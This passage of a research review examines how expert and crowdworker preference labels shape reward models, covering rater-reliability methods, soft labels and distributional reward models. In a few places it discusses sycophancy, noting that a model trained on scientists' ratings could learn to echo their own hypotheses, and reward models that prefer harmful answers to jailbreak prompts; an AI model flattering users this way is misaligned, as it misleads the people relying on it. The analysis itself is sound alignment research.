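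The way the researchers calculated the 61% also lowers it. They treated the first reviewer of one paper and the first reviewer of another as the same person, though they are usually different people. A strict reviewer on one paper and a lenient one on the other can therefore create a preference that nobody held. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that true agreement should be higher. If strictness accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores, for example, two reviewers who each scored both papers would agree about 64% of the time, more than the biology model's 62% on feasibility.

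Even an exact measure of how often two people agree would set too low a target for a model. Suppose that reviewers share a preference on every pair, and each independently follows it 73.5% of the time. Two reviewers would then agree on $0.735^2+0.265^2\approx61\%$ of pairs. A model that always predicted the shared preference would match either reviewer 73.5% of the time, because only the reviewer would ever depart from it. A fairer test would have a second scientist in the same field rate the same five ideas, or ask the first one to rate them again.

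#### Experts like their own ideas

The reward model also had an advantage over the conference reviewers because its prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses. Scientists rated ideas similar to their own higher for probability but lower for novelty. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical text, an increase of 0.1 went with a change of about 0.3 points in each rating.

Some of the reward model's accuracy may therefore come from measuring how closely an idea resembles the scientist's own hypothesis. The study's simple novelty metrics don't rule this out, because they compared each idea with the paper's background rather than with that hypothesis. A language model trained against the probability score could learn to repeat scientists' own hypotheses back to them, which would be sycophancy towards experts. The scientists were also rating ideas based on their own papers, which is close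 to the situation that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most bias. Bao and colleagues don't report training a language model against these rewards, so the risk is untested.

### Has anyone trained the same model on both groups?

No experiment appears to have trained a reward model on one group's ratings alone, even though MultiPref contains everything needed to do so. *ResponseRank* trained its reward models on experts' and crowdworkers' labels mixed together, as did Zhang and colleagues, and Jha did not train any reward models.

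Other projects used only one group of raters. For *Eeyore* (2025), a model that simulates a person with depression, ten mental health professionals compared pairs of replies, and the developers trained the model on 250 of their preferences. No lay people judged the same replies, so we can't tell what the professionals' expertise added. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) built creative-writing reward models from votes on Reddit stories and judged the results with a larger model trained on the same kind of votes. Anything that Reddit voters overvalue would therefore count as an improvement in both training and evaluation, as flattery may have done at OpenAI.

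Expert and lay ratings probably train the most different models in creative writing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies in which average readers preferred AI texts while literary experts preferred human ones. The groups may also respond to different features. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), an LLM judge scored texts for novelty and for whether their expressions made sense in context. The novelty scores matched the preferences of both experts and the crowd, but the scores for making sense matched only the crowd's. A reward model trained on crowd ratings might therefore penalize odd phrasing that one trained on expert ratings would accept.

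Reward models already in use seem to have learned little literary taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts that were similar in length and free of factual and grammatical errors. The models matched trained annotators' preferences only 52.7% of the time. Lay readers did not label the pairs, so the models might have predicted lay readers' preferences just as badly.

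*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, experts and lay people judged imitations of well-known authors by AI models and by trained writers. When the models worked from instructions and examples, experts preferred the human's writing 82.7% of the time and lay judges 44.0%. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on an author's books, the gap fell from 38.7 points to 6.7. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) suggests why. Expert readers objected to clichés and purple prose in the models' writing before fine-tuning, and praised the fine-tuned models for capturing an author's voice.

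Both studies trained models on books and used people only as judges, so they cannot show what either group's ratings would teach a model. But they show that a large gap between expert and lay judgments can nearly vanish when the texts change. A reward model trained on the first set of comparisons would have learned a disagreement that hardly applied to the second set.

A proper experiment would train one reward model on MultiPref's expert labels and another on its crowdworker labels, using the same pairs and the same number of votes. It would also train reward models on randomly mixed pools, since any two sets of noisy labels will produce somewhat different models. If the groups' disagreements are scattered across many unrelated features, the expert and crowd models should differ no more than the mixed-pool models differ from each other. If the disagreements are concentrated on one feature,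 such as length or reassurance, language models trained with the two reward models could behave very differently. New experts and new lay people would then have to judge both language models, and the facts would need a separate check. An LLM judge would be a poor substitute, since those tested on MultiPref agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts.

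## When is it right to treat disagreement as noise?

It is right to treat disagreement as noise when one answer really is better and raters' mistakes are mostly unrelated. Extra votes then cancel the mistakes, and a statistical model can estimate which raters make fewer of them. The approach fails when many raters share a mistake, because the raters who avoided it then look unreliable. It also fails when raters want different things from an answer, because their disagreement then doesn't come from mistakes.

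### How many crowdworkers equal one expert?

Suppose two answers give different doses of a painkiller and only one dose is safe. An expert picks the right answer 85% of the time and a crowdworker 65% of the time. If an odd number $n$ of crowdworkers vote, and each is right with probability $p$ regardless of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

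A majority vote of three crowdworkers is right $0.65^3+3\times0.65^2\times0.35\approx 72\%$ of the time. Five crowdworkers reach 76%, and it takes eleven to match the expert. Accuracy keeps rising as more are added, and 101 crowdworkers would be right 99.9% of the time. The strongest case for treating disagreement as noise is that a large enough crowd of mediocre raters beats any single expert, and nobody has to decide whose standards should count.

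Random mistakes also do limited damage to a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer A to B, but raters accidentally reverse a fifth of votes. A's share falls to $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$, and the best-fitting score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. A still scores higher, and would fall behind B only if raters reversed more than half.

That calculation assumes many votes. With fewer, a model can memorize individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them. *RE-PO* cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2024) in which a 10-point rise in the share of wrong labels could lower a trained model's win rate by tens of percentage points.

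### When extra votes stop helping

Now suppose that a quarter of the questions involve a common misconception, such as the belief that antibiotics cure colds. Crowdworkers are right 20% of the time on these questions and 80% of the time on the rest, so their average is still 65%.

| Crowdworkers voting | Right, if mistakes are unrelated | Right, if they share the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
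| 3 | 72% | 70% |
| 5 | 76% | 72% |
| 11 | 85% | 74% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 75% |

The crowd now never matches the expert. On questions with the misconception, adding votes lowers accuracy from 20% for one crowdworker to 1% for a majority of eleven. We can't detect this from the votes, because about 80% of crowdworkers agree with one another whether or not a question involves the misconception.

### Weighting raters by their reliability

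A simple majority vote also gives good raters too little weight. If one expert and three crowdworkers have equal votes, and a coin toss breaks ties, the result is right 79% of the time, less often than the expert alone.

When mistakes are unrelated, the best weight for a rater is the log-odds of being right:

$$w=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This follows from Bayes' rule, under which each vote multiplies the odds in favor of an answer by $p/(1-p)$. The expert's weight is 1.73 and a crowdworker's is 0.62, so one expert counts as about 2.8 crowdworkers. It therefore takes three crowdworkers to outvote the expert, and when all three disagree with the expert, they will be right 53% of the time.

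With these weights, adding three crowdworkers to one expert raises accuracy only from 85% to 85.5%. Crowdworkers help more when two experts disagree, because they can break the tie. Two experts and two crowdworkers, the combination in MultiPref, would be right 89% of the time.

#### The Dawid–Skene model

Developers rarely know how accurate their raters are. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates their accuracy from the votes alone. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to preference pairs.

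1. Start with a provisional label for each pair, such as the majority label.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional ones, and estimate how often the rater makes each kind of mistake, such as calling a tie when A is better.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters who make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true label of pair $i$ is $t$ is

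$$P(T_i=t\mid\text{votes})\;\propto\;\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is how common label $t$ is overall, $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ chose, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$ is the estimated probability that this rater chooses $y$ when the truth is $t$. When there are only two labels, and they are equally common and equally easy to mistake for each other, this gives the log-odds weights above.

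The model has no measure of difficulty, so a rater who happens to get many close pairs will look less reliable, although Huang and colleagues write that its reliability scores take the difficulty of the pairs into account. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension, GLAD, that addresses this by setting the probability of a correct label to $\sigma(\alpha_j\beta_i)$, where $\alpha_j$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is. When $\beta_i$ is near zero, even an excellent rater is right only about half the time.

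#### Reliability inside the Bradley–Terry model

Other methods estimate the raters' reliability and the reward scores together. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe two ways to do this. Crowd-BT, from 2013, gives rater $s$ a fixed probability $q_s$ of reporting the preference that the scores imply. The alternative, which Shejole and colleagues use, multiplies the score gap by the rater's competence $\beta_s$:

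$$P_{\text{Crowd-BT}}(A\succ B)=q_s\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-q_s)\,\sigma(-\Delta),\qquad P_{\text{scaled}}(A\succ B)=\sigma(\beta_s\Delta)$$

The two formulas describe different kinds of poor rater. If A leads by four points, a Crowd-BT rater with $q_s=0.65$ picks A 64% of the time, and a larger lead could never raise that above 65%. This fits a rater who clicks carelessly. A scaled rater with $\beta_s=0.5$ picks A 88% of the time, which fits a rater who notices large differences but misses small ones.

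The scaled version also multiplies each vote's effect on the scores by $\beta_s$. A rater with a competence of zero has no effect, and votes from a rater with negative competence count in reverse.

### Do reliability models help with real raters?

Shejole and colleagues tested their method on two sets of judgments from real crowdworkers, both for tasks with known answers. In one, 4,091 people judged which of two photographed faces was older. In the other, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. The plain Bradley–Terry model put 79.0% of face pairs in the right order, and the new method 79.2%. For the passages, the plain model got 68.0% right, the new method 69.6%, and Crowd-BT 70.0%.

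The gain on faces may be so small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age gaps. Each face also appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, enough to cancel many random mistakes.

The new method's advantage over the plain model became large only when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the pool. The spammers made the plain model's ranking much worse but harmed the new method's ranking less. This shows that reliability models can cope with spam and sabotage, but a dataset from paid and screened raters may contain little of either.

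#### Two tests on MultiPref

Two studies trained language models on preferences from MultiPref's 227 real raters. Both mainly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They evaluated the models with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length.

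Huang and colleagues raised the win rate of a Llama 3 model from 35.6% to 38.3%. The average MultiPref rater had an estimated reliability of 0.646, which is close to the accuracy implied by how often the experts agreed. They agreed on 49.9% of pairs. If each pair has one right label among A, B and tie, and mistakes are spread evenly over the other two, two raters with that level of agreement would each have to be right about 67% of the time. Both calculations assume that a right label exists, so neither figure is evidence that one does.

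The method also labeled 29% of pairs as ties, up from 12%, and left them out of training, which may explain much of the gain. A fair comparison would drop the same number of contested pairs without estimating rater reliability. Huang and colleagues got a similar improvement on HelpSteer2, from 28.8% to 31.8%, although that dataset does not identify its raters. They used each rating's position in the list, from one to six, as a stand-in for a person. They argue that scoring differs systematically by position, but six positions are not enough to identify which of about 1,000 crowdworkers to trust.

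One of the study's examples shows the limits of assuming a right answer. Two raters preferred one list of ways to keep food warm, and two preferred another. The method selected one list as better, although the choice is largely a matter of taste.

*RE-PO* raised the win rate of a Llama 3 model from 36.7% to 41.1% on MultiPref. It uses the language model in training as an additional judge of each label. If a rater has an estimated reliability of $\eta$, and the model gives the rater's choice a probability of $p$, the label is correct with an estimated probability of

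$$w=\frac{\eta\,p}{\eta\,p+(1-\eta)(1-p)}$$

Suppose a physician with a reliability of 0.9 corrects a common medical error that the model shares, so the model gives the physician's choice a probability of only 5%. Then $w$ is 0.32, so training still moves the model towards the physician's choice, but less than a third as strongly as if the method fully trusted the label. Many such labels would also lower the physician's estimated reliability, and if it fell below one half, training would move the model towards the error. *RE-PO* acknowledges that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust wrong labels, but reports no sign of this in its experiments. Its larger experiments treated all labels as coming from a single virtual rater, and its test of whether the method recovers true reliabilities used simulated errors.

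Jha found that LLM judges agree more with crowdworkers than with experts, so the win rates in both studies might also fail to penalize a method that discounted experts. Comparing the reliability scores of experts and crowdworkers could show whether Huang and colleagues' method did this, but they report only the overall distribution.

### How an expert comes to look unreliable

Consider again the crowd that shares a misconception on a quarter of the questions, and add a few experts. With enough crowdworkers, the provisional labels in the Dawid–Skene model are simply the crowd's majority choices. An expert agrees with them on

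$$0.75\times0.85+0.25\times0.15=67.5\%$$

of questions, and a typical crowdworker on 80%. The model therefore rates the crowdworker as more reliable, although the expert is really right 85% of the time and the crowdworker 65%. One crowdworker now counts as 1.9 experts. Repeating the steps does not correct this, because the crowd's votes keep confirming the provisional labels.

If the dataset contained only questions with the misconception, the expert would agree with the majority 15% of the time, and the model would count the expert's votes in reverse. The votes alone cannot show whether the expert or the majority is right, because in the scaled Bradley–Terry model, changing the sign of every score and every rater's competence leaves $\beta_s\Delta$, and so every predicted vote, the same. Deciding between them requires an additional assumption, which in practice is usually that the majority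 is right.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) shows how completely the majority of raters can determine the outcome. Its method learns whether to trust, ignore or reverse each rater's judgments while training simulated robots. The raters were also simulated. Some were accurate, some chose at random, and some tended to prefer the worse behavior.

| Simulated raters | Runs in which the method learned the right scores |
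|---|---|
| 3 accurate, 1 random | 100% |
| 3 accurate, 1 contrary | 100% |
| 1 accurate, 3 contrary | 0% |

When most raters were accurate, reversing the contrary raters' votes worked well. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the method succeeded about 85% of the time with one contrary rater in four, while the standard method almost never did. A consistently contrary rater can be more useful than a random one, because reversed votes still carry information. In the last row of the table, however, the method reversed the votes of the only accurate rater.

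Experts would rarely contradict the crowd on everything. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated raters who were contrary only some of the time, the method gave their votes little weight but did not reverse them. It would probably treat an expert who differs from the crowd only on certain questions the same way. The risk is greatest when a developer adds a few experts to a large crowd. It is smaller in MultiPref, where half the votes come from experts.

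Recording which raters are experts also helps. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. A developer who knows each rater's background can at least compare the groups directly.

#### Estimating whether users pay attention

Chat users judge answers to their own questions, which they often understand better than a hired rater would, but nobody checks whether they read the answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user answers from two models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer in a share $\mu$ of comparisons, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

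$$\frac12+\eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right)$$

With $\mu=0.74$, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model's answer about 37 times in 50 comparisons, and someone clicking at random would pick it about 25 times.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who made 50 comparisons each, with a reward model standing in for an attentive user. They then trained a language model on labels from only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In their four main tests, this filtering raised its win rate against the untrained model by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering made no difference when the two models that wrote the answers were equally good, because attentive and careless users then behaved alike.

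The method could also discard careful people with unusual preferences. A physician who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers to the stronger model's longer ones about half the time would look like someone clicking at random. The simulation could not reveal this problem because every attentive user in it followed the same reward model.

### What a reward model learns from opposed preferences

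When two groups want opposite things, pooling their votes can train a reward model to score responses on a trivial feature. Suppose half the raters are experts who prefer technical precision, and half are lay people who prefer plain language. Each group's preference is worth 2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, and both groups also like bullet points, worth 0.3 points.

If raters compare a precise answer without bullet points to a plain answer with them, 85% of experts and 9% of lay people choose the precise answer. That is 47% overall, so the plain answer wins. If the precise answer has the bullet points instead, it wins with 53%. The two groups' preferences about precision cancel out, so a reward model trained on the pooled votes learns only to favor bullet points. A reliability model would not solve the problem, because it could fit the votes better by treating one group as right and reversing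 the other group's votes.

No experiment seems to have confirmed this by comparing reward models trained on opposed raters with those trained on compatible raters. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) argues that reducing complex judgments to a single choice may teach models to favor longer or more polite answers, but it presents this as motivation rather than a finding.

There is better evidence that reward models rely on superficial features, whatever the cause. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), features such as length and formatting had an average correlation of 0.36 with trained models' preferences, but −0.12 with people's. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models may rely too heavily on a small set of easy examples in which the longer answer wins. Opposed preferences could worsen this bias by canceling more meaningful signals, but ordinary training data might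 produce it anyway.

### Conditions for treating disagreement as noise

Disagreement should be treated as noise only when raters are answering the same question and would accept a correction. A physician who overlooked a wrong dose would accept one, but a physician who prefers a shorter answer would not. Questions about what privacy policies mean often meet this condition, since the readings crowdworkers settled on nearly always matched those of law and policy students.

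Developers can sometimes make it right to treat disagreement as noise by fixing the standard in advance. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them. Raters checked a small part of the data against guidelines written for each pair, using search engines to check facts and running code to test it. Language models then extended these judgments to the rest. With the plain Bradley–Terry loss, an 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for a leading earlier model with 70 billion parameters. Its lead was 10.7 points on a test of correctness and 6.4 on a test of human preferences. The larger lead on correctness is consistent with label cleaning helping most where answers are right or wrong, although the amount of data also changed.

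Crowdworkers' mistakes also have to be largely unrelated. A developer can test this by collecting many crowd votes on a sample of pairs that experts have judged. In the example with unrelated mistakes, the crowd's majority would agree with an expert on 61% of pairs with one crowdworker and 75% with eleven, and agreement would keep rising towards 85% as more were added. With the shared misconception, agreement would level off at just under 68%. A plateau like that could mean either a shared mistake or a different standard, so someone would have to examine the pairs on which the majority and the expert still disagree.

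If the developer uses a reliability model, accurate votes must also outweigh shared mistakes within each subject, not just across the whole dataset. Where experts are scarce, the developer can score raters on questions with known answers, or set the experts' weight in advance rather than infer it from the crowd's votes. Each rater must also make enough judgments for a stable estimate of their reliability. Most of the MultiPref raters with very low reliability scores in Huang and colleagues' study had rated very few pairs.

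## What is gained by predicting the spread of ratings?

Reward models that predict the spread of ratings are better than ordinary ones at finding pairs of responses that people disagree about, and the best of them predict preferences just as accurately. There is much less evidence that they lead to better language models. A predicted spread doesn't show who disagrees or why, and developers still have to decide how the language model should handle the disagreement.

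### Training on the share of votes

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to use a soft label. If three raters prefer A and one prefers B, the training target is 0.75 instead of 1. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes such a label as an estimate of the probability that people prefer A, based on several raters' votes or an AI model's scores. Soft labels limit the best score gap between A and B, as training on every vote separately does. For a 3–1 vote, the best gap is about 1.10.

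Four votes give only a rough estimate. If 60% of people prefer A, four raters will vote 3–1 for A 35% of the time and unanimously for A 13% of the time. The reward model has to average out these errors over many similar pairs.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares soft labels with majority labels. After training on MultiPref, the majority-label model was right on 75.9% of pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs are meant to have a clearly better answer, and the soft-label model on 71.7%. The soft-label model was more accurate on PPE-P, a benchmark of ordinary users' preferences, at 59.3% compared with 57.1%. After training on HelpSteer3, a newer Nvidia dataset, the soft-label model was more accurate on both benchmarks, by about 2 points on RewardBench and 1 point on PPE-P. Soft labels therefore don't always improve accuracy,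 but majority labels tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable.

Many datasets have only one vote per pair. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, filled the gap by having Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times. They turned the agreement among its judgments into a margin, which they used in the loss much as Bao and colleagues used theirs:

$$m=\frac{|n_A-5|}{5}$$

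Here $n_A$ is the number of judgments for A. A 10–0 result gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 result 0.6, and a 5–5 result 0, so training pushes the scores further apart when more of the judgments agree.

In a test of this margin-based regularization, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the margin raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates from 0.57 to 0.63. On the other 44 pairs, the correlation stayed at 0.80. The improvement is small, and the test compares one language model's repeated judgments with three people's guesses about the public, both of which are substitutes for a real vote.

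A reward model trained with soft labels or margins still gives each answer a single score. When two answers have the same score, they may be so similar that raters don't care which one they get, or half of raters may strongly prefer the technical answer and half the plain one. A reward model has to predict more than one number per answer to tell these cases apart.

### A mean and a variance for each answer

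A mean-variance reward model represents an answer's score as a bell curve with a predicted mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In the model, a rater's preference between answers A and B depends on the difference between a score drawn from A's curve and one drawn from B's. Zhang and colleagues assigned labels to ranges of that difference. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 means that A is slightly better, and more than 1.5 means that A is much better. Negative differences favor B in the same way.

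Suppose A's mean is 0.5 higher than B's, and the two scores vary independently. The model then predicts these shares of labels:

| Label | Each variance is 1 | Each variance is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 24% | 1% |
| A slightly better | 26% | 49% |
| Tie | 26% | 49% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 1% |
| B much better | 8% | 0% |

A's average lead is the same in both columns, but almost a quarter of raters prefer B when the variances are larger, and almost none do when they are smaller. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares are close to the raters' actual labels.

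The scores may not vary independently, because a person who dislikes long answers will mark down both of two long ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow for a correlation $\rho$ during training, which makes the variance of the difference

$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

The correlation $\rho$ is set higher for pairs that more raters called a tie. With variances of 1, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the share of raters who prefer B from 24% to 16%.

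#### Zhang and colleagues' experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from the same dataset. They compared their method with an earlier one from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). The earlier method ignores ties, preference strength and the correlation. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier to predict the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5.

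Accuracy in the table is how often a model favored the answer that an individual rater chose. Detection is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more contested than a randomly chosen undivided pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For models with one score per answer, a small gap between the two scores counted as a sign of division. For mean-variance models, large variances also counted.

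| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.651 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined scores | – | – | 0.669 | 0.488 |
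| Regression, all scores | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Earlier mean-variance method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The new mean-variance method matched Bradley–Terry on accuracy and was better at detecting disagreement on both datasets. The classifier was the best detector on HelpSteer2 but lost about two points of accuracy.

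The single-score models were slightly worse than chance at detecting disagreement from a small gap between two answers' scores, probably because raters agreed that many such pairs were tied. When most raters called a tie, the Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favored answer an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.79 when they agreed on a winner.

A detection score of 0.615 is still low for practical use. Suppose 55 of 500 pairs are strongly divided, about the share in MultiPref, and a developer flags the 50 that the model rates most contested. If the model's ratings of divided and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, about 10 of the flagged pairs will be divided, compared with 5 or 6 in a random selection. The developer will miss the other 45 or so divided pairs. This accuracy is good enough for deciding where to collect more votes, but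 not for deleting pairs automatically. Physicians' disagreement seems harder to predict, since Borgohain and Mariathas report a score of only 0.58 on the same scale for HealthBench.

#### Votes alone do not fix the size of the spread

Fang and colleagues prove that a mean-variance model cannot learn the size of the variances from votes that record only the winner. In the example above, with variances of 1, A wins 64% of the time. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves that at 64%, so the votes fit both versions equally well.

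Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs largely avoid this problem. Doubling would raise the predicted share of raters who call A much better from 24% to 43%, which the labels could rule out. Developers who record only which answer won lose the information needed to fix the scale.

Fang and colleagues' own solution adds two quality thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on the standard bell curve that match the shares of people who place an answer above each threshold, the standard deviation is

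$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and 84% of people place an answer above 0 and 50% place it above 2. Then $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so the answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.

The experiments, however, used a score from another reward model or an LLM judge to label each answer good, normal or bad, instead of measuring such shares. Models trained this way on HelpSteer3 reached up to 83.8% on RewardBench and 63.0% on PPE-P, compared with 79.4% and 60.9% for soft-label Bradley–Terry. Some of that gain may come from copying a capable judge, and the learned variance may partly measure how hard the judge's verdict is to predict, not how much people disagree.

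### Can a model capture several opposing camps?

A bell curve has one peak, so it fits poorly if half of the raters give an answer a 1 and the other half give it a 5. Some newer models can predict a distribution of any shape.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes the probabilities that a language model assigns to writing each digit from 1 to 9 as its rating. The chance that A wins is the probability that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

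$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p_A(s)\sum_{t<s}p_B(t)$$

On the same 32-billion-parameter language model, replacing this method with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Adding labels for good, normal and bad answers reduced the error in the model's confidence from 10.6% to 5.2%. The main experiments do not test whether a wide distribution means that people disagree. With one label per pair, training pushes the chosen answer's rating towards 9 and the rejected answer's towards 1, even if many people would have chosen differently.

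Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did run that test in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their model starts from a random number and removes the noise step by step until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores, which can have several peaks. On HelpSteer2, the samples had more than one peak for 38% of answers whose helpfulness ratings were within a point of each other, and for 63% of answers that received both low and high ratings. The model therefore detects some of the disagreement, but it also predicts a split for more than a third of the answers that raters largely agreed on.

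Wang and colleagues' model predicted helpfulness ratings more closely than a forecast that gave every answer the same distribution. For correctness, that forecast was slightly better on two of three measures. Wang and colleagues did not compare their model with one that predicts a separate bell curve for each answer, so we cannot tell from these results that allowing the predicted distribution to have several peaks helps.

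It is also hard to tell whether raters form camps. Wang and colleagues found separated clusters in 28% of HelpSteer2's sets of helpfulness ratings, but each set has only three to five ratings. Suppose raters' scores follow a distribution with a single peak, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% for the five scores in order. Three such raters will leave an unused score between two of their ratings 40% of the time. Distinguishing two camps from a scattered group would require many more ratings per answer.

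### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more general reason to predict a spread: raters' choices can depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the rater's profession, the patient they imagined, or their understanding of the word "helpful".

In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families. These users prefer answers without information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The reward model therefore learns to give low scores to answers that include this information, even though it helps the students who need it far more than it bothers the others.

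Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. The average benefit is 3.2 points, but four out of five users would vote against including the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has, because a vote does not record how much the outcome matters to the voter.

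If raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, a Bradley–Terry model provably ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each answer beats the others. For example, suppose 60% of raters are lay people who rank three answers plain, mixed, technical, and 40% are experts who rank them mixed, technical, plain. The mixed answer wins, even though most raters rank the plain one first.

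| Answer | Beats plain | Beats mixed | Beats technical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Technical | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The mixed answer gets the highest score, although the plain answer beats each of the others in direct comparisons. If the dataset left out the technical answer, the plain answer would score highest. A compromise may be a good outcome here, but whether it wins depends on which answers happened to be in the dataset.

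#### Detecting a hidden conflict

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their methods on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs of answers on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half alone and on both together, without labeling which standard applied to each pair. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers' mean scores rather than from the spread around each mean. In the models that predict a mean and variance for each answer, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. A developer could use such a drop as a sign that a dataset combines conflicting standards.

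They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer. Some models scored each answer by its average predicted score, and others by a very pessimistic estimate, the score that only 1% of its predicted scores fall below.

| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
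|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, pessimistic | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score distribution, average | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score distribution, pessimistic | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting the spread of ratings helped only when the spread was used to score answers. When answers were scored by their average predicted rating, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. Pessimistic scoring, which takes the spread into account, lowered the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, but helpfulness accuracy was about two points below the ordinary model's.

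Pessimism works here because the harmful answers are the ones on which the two standards conflict. In the Pell Grant example, it would make the result worse. With the numbers above, the standard deviation of the benefit is 8.4 points, so subtracting just 0.4 standard deviations from the average benefit lowers the score from 3.2 to −0.2. Including the information would then score lower than leaving it out, because only a minority needs it.

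### Several reward models that vote

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the spread with a small set of reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if the share of its models that prefer A matches the share of people who do. For a 3–1 vote, three of four equally weighted models should prefer A. In general, if model $j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, the aim for every pair is

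$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\left[r_j(A)>r_j(B)\right]\approx \text{share of people who prefer } A$$

Each model in the set has its own consistent ranking of answers, which a variance does not provide. If people who want technical answers also want short ones, one model can represent both preferences.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. The number of models needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. In practice, they train one model on soft labels, train the next on the remaining error, and so on.

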